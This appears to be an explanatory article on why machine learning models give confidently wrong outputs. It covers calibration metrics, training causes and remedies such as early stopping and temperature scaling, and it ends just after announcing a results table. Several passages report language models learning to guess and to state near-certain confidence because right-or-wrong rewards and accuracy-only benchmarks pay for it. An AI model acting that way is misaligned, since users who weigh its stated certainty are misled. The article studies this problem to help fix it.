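# Training objectives that discourage confidently wrong outputs, compared with simpler and after-the-fact remedies

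## What is a confidently wrong output, and how is it measured?

A machine learning model is confidently wrong when it gives an incorrect output and assigns a high probability to that output being correct. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph of a wolf "dog" with probability 0.99, or a language model (a program that generates text) might invent a court ruling and say it is 95% sure the ruling exists. The same mistakes would do less damage if the model gave a probability of 40%, because a person or another program would have a reason to hold the answer back and check it.

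Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to lower a *loss*, a formula that scores how bad the outputs are. Later stages of language-model training often aim to raise a *reward* instead. A loss or reward can ignore confidence, or it can penalize confident errors more heavily. Researchers have built many of the second kind, but there are much simpler alternatives: stopping training sooner, softening the training targets, or correcting the confidence numbers after training. Which method works best depends a good deal on how one measures success, since a method can look excellent on one measure of confidence and useless on another.

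### Counting confident errors

The obvious measure is the number of wrong outputs above a chosen confidence level. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counted these for question-answering models from six AI labs, which rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers with a usable rating, 120 (72%) had a rating of 80 or more, and only 15 had a rating below 50. The count depends on who grades the answers. Under a provisional re-scoring of which answers were wrong, the 72% fell to about 50%.

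The measured rate of confidently wrong outputs also depends on the denominator. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) defines a "high-confidence error rate" as the share of all cases in which the output is wrong and the confidence is at least 9 out of 10. Meta AI had a rate of 31.7%, Perplexity AI 15.0% and ChatGPT 6.7%. A model that gets 90% of cases right cannot exceed 10% on this measure, even if it gives full confidence to every mistake. In that case, its rate as a share of wrong answers would be 100%.

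*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and calling a wrong answer with a suitable hedge a hypothesis. Most people use "hallucination" for any invented fact, so the proposal would also narrow the word's usual meaning.

Counting only the errors at or above a confidence cutoff can be misleading. If the cutoff is 80%, a model whose confidence never rises above 79% has no errors to count, however badly it performs. Most research therefore uses measures that cover the whole range of confidence.

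### Where the confidence number comes from

There are three common places to read confidence from, and they can disagree about the same answer.

The simplest is a **class probability**. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or *logit*, for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

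A classifier that produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Its answer is the class with the largest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses that probability as the classifier's confidence. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the answer. Confidence can therefore grow during training without any gain in accuracy, and it can be reduced afterwards by dividing all the logits by the same number, greater than 1 (temperature scaling).

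A language model applies softmax too, but it does so once for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. The **probability of a whole text** $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Because the probabilities are multiplied, long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a text probability of 0.36. The usual fix is length normalisation, which takes the $T$-th root of the product, in this case 0.95. Neither number is quite the probability that the answer is *right*, because a correct answer can have dozens of wordings that share the probability among them. Even for multiple-choice questions, the measured confidence depends on which tokens are counted as the answer, according to *Calibration as a First-Class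 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

Finally, **stated confidence** is a number or a phrase such as "80% sure" that the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. Anyone can collect it from a commercial model without access to its logits, and it is what users see. But the numbers need not behave like probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The ratings should have added up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer, and from about 135% to 243% when the option came from the user.

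Studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that changing how the two are compared can reverse the result, even for identical answers. A claim that a training method "improves confidence" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

### Calibration

Given a confidence for each output and a judgement of whether the output is right, the best-known test is calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the outputs with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

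$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A *reliability diagram* shows how close a model comes to this. It sorts outputs into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal mean calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a large dip may involve only a few cases.

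*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With $n$ outputs in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right outputs in a bin and conf is the bin's average confidence. Zero is the ideal. Leaving out the bins and the absolute value gives a simpler figure, average confidence minus overall accuracy, whose sign shows whether a model is overconfident (positive) or underconfident (negative) on the whole.

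Developers of language models seldom report how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

ECE is a diagnostic. The losses that training actually lowers work output by output, and two of them come up constantly.

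*Cross-entropy*, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer $y$:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y$$

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer given with total confidence makes the average loss infinite.

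The *Brier score* is gentler. It squares the difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = (c - o)^2$$

The worst possible value is 1. (For classifiers there is a version that adds up the squared differences over all classes. With two classes it comes out exactly twice as large.)

Both are *proper scoring rules*: their expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. For the Brier score this takes two lines to check. If an output is right with true probability $q$ and the model reports $c$, the expected score is

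$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, so the minimum lies at $c = q$. The absolute difference $|c - o|$ lacks this property, and training on it would produce overconfidence. For an answer that is right 80% of the time, an honest report of 0.8 receives an average penalty of 0.32, while a report of 1.0 receives only 0.20.

### Telling right from wrong

Calibration concerns averages, and a model can get its averages right without any ability to pick out its own mistakes. The standard measure of that ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties need a rule, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the usual one, which counts each tie as half:

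$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^+ = C^-)$$

$C^+$ is the confidence in the right output and $C^-$ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that language models' AUROC on realistic factual questions clusters between 0.70 and 0.85, well short of 1. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95 upward.

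Researchers disagree somewhat over whether calibration or separation matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment because it ignores the confidence values themselves. Yona and colleagues recommend measures of separation ahead of calibration. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the use. Someone weighing an 80% chance of being right against the consequences of a mistake needs the 80% to be accurate. A good ranking is enough for choosing which tenth of the answers to double-check. Neither measure is enough to assess confident errors. For example, a model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though all its errors are confident.

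### Ten answers, two models

These measures can give very different results. For example, two models might each answer ten questions and get eight right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 0.95 to its eight right answers and one of its wrong answers, and 0.2 to the other.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.075 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.096 |
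| Cross-entropy on right/wrong (0 is best) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Errors at 0.8 or more | 2 | 1 |
| Errors at 0.9 or more | 0 | 1 |

Model A's ECE is zero because its confidence equals its accuracy. Model B gives nine answers with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 8/9, a gap of 0.061, and one answer with a confidence of 0.2 and an accuracy of zero, a gap of 0.2. Its ECE is the sum of these gaps weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.075.

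Model A has the better ECE, but it is the less useful model. It gives all ten answers the same confidence, so a user relying on that confidence can only accept them all or reject them all. A user of Model B who rejects every answer below 0.5 loses one wrong answer and no right ones. Model B also scores better on the Brier score, cross-entropy and AUROC. However, the last row of the table shows that B still has an error at 0.95, so someone who cares only about errors above 0.9 would prefer A.

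### The two parts of a loss

The Brier score can prefer Model B despite its worse calibration because it measures two things at once. Meteorologists, who have scored rain forecasts for decades, ran into this early. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every single day is perfectly reliable and tells nobody anything. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the expected value of any strictly proper score, over any finite set of outcomes, splits into a part for reliability and a part for information. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write the split for machine learning as

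$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(f(X), C)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's prediction and $C$ is the average actual outcome when the model makes that prediction. $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $e$ measures the uncertainty that remains even if one knows $C$. With cross-entropy, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $e$ is Shannon's entropy. With the Brier score for right and wrong outputs, $d$ is the squared difference and $e$ is $C(1-C)$.

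Model A has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model B has a calibration error of about 0.007 and a refinement error of about 0.089, so nearly all of its loss is refinement error. Relabelling B's 0.95 as 0.889 and its 0.2 as 0 removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score from 0.096 to 0.089. This example treats the ten answers as if they stood for thousands, since ten are too few to fit a correction in practice. Relabelling can't improve Model A's score because all its answers have the same label.

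Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible relabelling of a model's confidences. It is closely related to AUROC, but the two can disagree. A model that gave 0.1 to every right answer and 0.9 to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 0, the worst possible, and a refinement error of 0, the best possible, because relabelling 0.1 as 1 and 0.9 as 0 would remove all the loss.

Separating calibration error from refinement error also helps in interpreting published scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished four-option questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of a guesser who picks at random and always reports 25%. The paper treats this as a failure of calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can also do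 worse than 0.1875. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% scores 0.25. The worst score, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, does show miscalibration, because refinement error on right/wrong outcomes can't exceed 0.25, so at least 0.117 must be calibration error. The paper also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models in question both scored 0.103, so this finding matters little.

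### Why ECE alone misleads

ECE remains the most common headline number in this field, and it has worse problems than the one in the ten-answer example.

First, ECE is easy to game. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial corrections can look state-of-the-art when a paper reports calibration without measures of predictive quality. The most extreme correction replaces every confidence with the model's overall accuracy, which turns any model into Model A. Milder versions occur in practice. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections across nearly 2,000 experiments and found that those that sort confidences into bins and give each bin a single value ranked very well on ECE but seriously worsened the Brier score.

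Errors inside a bin can also cancel. Suppose half the outputs in a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 have confidence 0.65 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.75 and are right 65% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although every confidence in it is off by ten points and the less confident outputs are right more often. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer outputs in each, which makes the measured accuracy noisier. If a perfectly calibrated model has five answers in a bin at 0.8, their accuracy will miss 0.8 by 0.13 on average through chance alone, and ECE counts all of that as miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) studied the squared version of the measure and proved that the usual estimate needs a number of samples proportional to the number of bins. A version that subtracts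 the bias needs a number proportional to only the square root of the number of bins.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem that no method can reliably estimate the true squared calibration error for every model and data distribution, however large the sample, without assumptions about how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence. The paper proposes a measure that sorts outputs by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbouring pairs, without using bins. The measure's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error and is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

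These problems with ECE may matter less for comparing methods than the theory suggests. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, computed 102 measurements on 117,702 trained image classifiers. They found that ECE ranks networks much as most other calibration measures do, including cross-entropy and the Brier score, but not measures that check each class separately. This is fairly good evidence that noise and binning do not greatly distort comparisons between small image classifiers. It is weaker evidence for models whose confidence barely varies, because ECE then mostly reflects accuracy.

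*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes a small model whose stated confidence stayed close to 0.9 while its token probabilities varied. On clean photographs the two signals looked alike in a reliability diagram, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probabilities. The mechanism is the same as Model A's. The test had only 100 clean images, and the model got about one of them wrong, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

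### Three kinds of remedy

The remedies for confident errors differ in when they act and what they change.

**Simple training remedies** don't change the standard loss formula. *Early stopping* keeps the version of the model that did best on some measure on held-out data during training. *Label smoothing* lowers the target probability for the right answer from 1 to something like 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the wrong answers, whose targets would otherwise be 0.

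**Structured objectives** change the loss or reward so that it depends jointly on confidence and correctness. For example, a language model's reward might include a Brier score on its stated confidence, which penalizes a wrong answer given at 95% confidence more than one given at 30%.

**Post-hoc fixes** adjust a trained model's confidences without changing the model itself. A developer uses the model's outputs on held-out data to fit a function that maps raw confidences to better-calibrated ones, then applies that function to later outputs. Temperature scaling is the standard example.

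Early stopping and label smoothing act during training, so they are not post-hoc fixes, although both need little extra compute and early stopping uses held-out data, as a post-hoc fix does. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) also classes label smoothing as a training-time method, alongside focal loss, a structured objective that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. One can train with a special loss, stop early and still rescale the logits at the end, and a recent stopping rule picks the version of the model that will be best after such a correction.

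A function applied to a finished model's predictions can lower calibration error, but Berta and colleagues point out in *CalArena* that it can never lower refinement error. Training can change both, for better or worse. If a structured objective only improves calibration, a correction that takes minutes to fit may do the same job. The objective is worth the extra effort only if the model's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones better than before.

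## Why does ordinary training produce confident errors?

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities give the best average score on new cases. But training lowers the average over a fixed set of examples, which a classifier may see hundreds of times, and the model can become overconfident as a result. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident after training with cross-entropy, and language models tend to become overconfident in the later stages of their training.

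### When the training set has no mistakes left

A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly. The ideal probability for each training label is then 1, and the network can get closer to 1 just by enlarging its logits.

For example, suppose a classifier produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for every image. It gets all its training images right and 90% of new images right, and when it is wrong, the correct class is the one with the logit of 2. Doubling the logits has these effects:

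| | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 8, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy on training images | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy on new images | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy on new images | 90% | 90% |

The training loss falls by almost 90%, so training will keep pushing in this direction. On new images the loss rises, because the 10% of answers that are wrong now add much more to it. No finite logits bring the training loss to zero, so this push never quite stops.

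Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, cross-entropy on held-out images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have chosen an overconfident one. ECE also grew as the researchers made networks deeper or wider, and it shrank as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

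Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for 350 epochs (passes through the training data). After epoch 150, the average loss on test images rose. The whole rise came from images the network misclassified, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in its predictions, both right and wrong. The weights of its last layer also grew, as one would expect if training was enlarging the logits.

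Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, compared calibration on training images with calibration on new ones. They start from an inequality that is true of any two numbers:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

The first term was close to zero for every kind of network tested, even early in training, when the networks still made many mistakes. The second was no larger than the gap between the test and training error rates. If both findings hold, a network that does about as well on new images as on its training images must be well calibrated.

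Carrell and colleagues trained one network to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 images. Early in training, its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it still got more than 20% of the test images wrong. By the end, its test ECE was close to its test error rate. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so this network was about as overconfident as a classifier can be. Networks that received fresh images on every pass kept a low test ECE throughout. Carrell and colleagues present these findings as general patterns with exceptions, and their main experiments used small synthetic images.

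### When a proper loss does give calibration

Unlimited fresh data would make the training loss equal the expected loss, but even that isn't always enough to produce a calibrated model. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show this with a simple case in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Two classes are equally common. Inputs from class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression ends up badly miscalibrated because it can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which can't match those steps. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher cross-entropy, so training moves away from it.

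Their general result says exactly when the problem disappears. For a strictly proper loss $\ell$, a model $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling $\kappa$ of its probabilities lowers the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, f(x))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

This follows quickly from the split of a loss into calibration error and refinement error, because relabelling can remove only the calibration error. The harder theorem covers models that are only roughly calibrated. If gentle relabellings, which move nearby probabilities by similar amounts, can't reduce the loss much, the model must be close to calibrated, and the reverse also holds.

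Błasiok and colleagues argue that a well-trained network should meet this condition because a few extra layers could compute any gentle relabelling, so training should already have found any easy improvement that one offers. This argument is a heuristic, not a proof, but it fits the history. The overconfident classifiers of 2017 had memorized small datasets, so they stopped improving on new images long before they stopped improving on their training images. Models trained on enormous datasets have much less opportunity to memorize them.

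Some recent image models are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The three older models were overconfident, while the three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. This made the newer models' calibration worse on familiar images, although it helped on some shifted data. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models differ from the older ones in design, pretraining and regularization (techniques that discourage memorizing), so the comparison can't identify the cause. It does show that making classifiers bigger and more accurate doesn't inevitably make them overconfident.

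### Language models start out fairly well calibrated

A language model's first and longest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers call the result a *base model*. Many models go through this text only once, so Błasiok and colleagues' argument gives reason to expect base models to be well calibrated, at least on the next token.

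Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

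The proposed explanation is again that training finds the easy ways to lower loss. Suppose that on some questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer a bit less likely. This requires its probabilities for the first token to reflect how likely it is to end up at that answer. That is feasible for "What is the capital of France?" but much harder when the answer depends on a page of working the model hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one of the three steps in this argument and support the other two with weaker theorems and experiments.

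A calibrated base model can still invent facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that some errors are unavoidable after pretraining, even on text without a single falsehood:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the error rate from using the model's own probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and invalid statements. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures one simple kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If the model's probabilities can't separate true birthdays from false ones, the model will also generate false ones.

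For arbitrary facts, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that a 2026 follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed this relationship.

The model assigns these errors a low probability, even though it states them confidently. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday would give each date about 0.3%. But the reader sees a single date in a plain sentence, with no sign that 364 others were about as likely. Later training could teach the model to say that it is unsure, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. In practice, though, later training often makes overconfidence worse.

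### How instruction tuning raises confidence

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning). Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the *reward model*, learns which responses people prefer and scores new responses accordingly.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their released, instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Every tuned model was more accurate than its base version but worse calibrated. Expected calibration error rose least in Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421. The chat format accounted for only about a sixth of the average increase, and the rest remained when the tuned models received the questions in the base models'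 format.

Released models have usually been through several kinds of tuning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned base models themselves on example responses alone, without reinforcement learning. On a test in 42 languages, the ECE of the small model Gemma2-2B rose from 0.051 to 0.185 with one set of examples and to 0.317 with another, while Mistral-7B's ECE barely changed with either set. In Yoruba, which the examples didn't include, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. Imitating examples can therefore cause overconfidence even without human feedback, but how much depends heavily on the model and the data. Label smoothing reduced the miscalibration.

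Nobody has established the mechanism. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, suggests that the training that produces the chat version leads to a kind of overfitting, which would be the same problem seen earlier in image classifiers. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) points instead to theory that links calibration to how varied a model's internal representations are. Human feedback may also contribute. Leng and colleagues found earlier that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are right, and a model trained on those scores will learn to sound sure.

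### Rewards that make guessing pay

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks the final answer instead of using human preferences. The reward is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even with a 1% chance, guessing has the higher average reward. Kalai and colleagues state the general rule that when graders give only 1 or 0 and abstaining always gets 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

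They argue that the same arithmetic affects language models through benchmarks, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training methods and models. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its grading guidelines could score "I don't know" lower than a response with factual errors.

Their best example involves two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

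| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini in its normal mode, despite o4-mini's much higher error rate. The last row suggests that the two models know about the same amount and differ mostly in their willingness to guess. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument to calibration, which they expect to keep getting worse as long as developers don't measure it.

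A right-or-wrong reward gives a model a reason to answer when it is unsure, but no reason to claim that the answer is 95% certain. If the grader checks only the final answer, "1912, but I'm guessing" scores the same as "1912, definitely". Because the reward favors neither, experiments are needed to find out how much confidence models express after training on it.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, they asked the model to state its confidence. They also tested it on six sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

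| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets, after RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

After RLVR, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), and AUROC is at chance. A model that states about 100% confidence in every answer would produce exactly these numbers. RLVR seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA and harmed it elsewhere, but the ECE on HotpotQA fell because the model got more questions right. Its stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right.

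Token probabilities also become more overconfident. When Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, its average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even as accuracy improved.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a model can earn the maximum right-or-wrong reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. This doesn't establish their claim that the reward drives the model to do so, because any spread over several correct responses earns the same reward. However, the reward does nothing to stop the concentration or to keep it from carrying over to questions the model gets wrong.

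### A proper reward that still causes overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that using a proper scoring rule as the reward, an obvious fix, can fail because of a detail in the training algorithm. They studied GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common choice for RLVR. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

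The trouble comes from the division when outcomes are random. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and a group holds two predictions, 0.8 and 0.99. If the event happens, 0.99 beats the group average by 0.107. If it doesn't, 0.99 falls short by 1.498. On average its result is

$$0.8 \times 0.107 - 0.2 \times 1.498 \approx -0.21$$

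so training should make the overconfident prediction less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into exactly 1, and the average becomes

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$$

Training now favours 0.99. The division has shrunk the rare, heavy penalty that was supposed to keep the model honest.

In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292 and an AUROC of 0.69. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it gave 0.036 and 0.72, and two other standard algorithms that also skip this step did about as well. Accuracy was almost identical in all four cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

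## How much does stopping training early help?

If extra training inflates a model's confidence without teaching it much, an obvious remedy is to train for less time. Developers rarely know in advance when to stop, so they save a copy of the model after each epoch, score every copy on held-out data (the *validation set*), and keep the one with the best score. The effect of early stopping on confidence therefore depends on which score they use.

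The classifier with logits of 4, 2 and 1 shows why. Doubling its logits raised its cross-entropy on new images without changing its accuracy. If we chose between the two versions by validation accuracy, they would tie, and even a slight gain in accuracy would make us choose the overconfident one. Choosing by validation cross-entropy favours the less confident version. This is the usual criterion, and it does restrain confidence, but Berta and colleagues argue that it is the wrong one for anyone who can correct the model's confidence afterwards.

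### Two errors with different low points

Validation loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. When Berta and colleagues tracked both in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the two reached their lowest points at different epochs. Growing overconfidence raises calibration error, but refinement error may keep falling because the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart.

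Suppose training goes like this (the numbers are invented):

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps epoch 40, although other epochs do better on each of the two errors. If the developer then removes the calibration error, the loss is 0.27 at epoch 40 and 0.24 at epoch 80, so epoch 80 is the better one to keep, even though it looked worse before the correction. Without a correction, epoch 40 is still the right choice.

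### Stopping on the corrected loss

Because refinement error is the loss left after the best possible relabelling, estimating it means searching for that relabelling. Trying every possible one on a few thousand validation examples would simply memorize them. Berta and colleagues therefore allow only temperature scaling, which has a single number to fit. Their procedure has four steps:

1. After each epoch, find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set.
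2. Record that lowest value.
3. When training ends, keep the epoch with the smallest recorded value.
4. Apply that epoch's temperature to the model's later predictions.

Fitting the temperature takes 30 rounds of a simple search, so it adds little time to each epoch. Cross-validation, which avoids fitting the temperature and scoring the result on the same validation examples, did no better. The main drawback is that training has to continue past the point where validation loss is lowest, so the procedure gives up the computing time that early stopping normally saves.

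Berta and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Ranjan and colleagues with finding large gains from choosing an epoch by its corrected loss. Berta and colleagues add an explanation of those gains through refinement error.

### How large are the gains?

In the image experiments, Berta and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a wider network, WideResNet, ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each run lasted 300 epochs, with 10% of the training images held back for validation. The table shows the average cross-entropy on test images for four measures used to choose the stopping epoch. They applied temperature scaling to every model at the end, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

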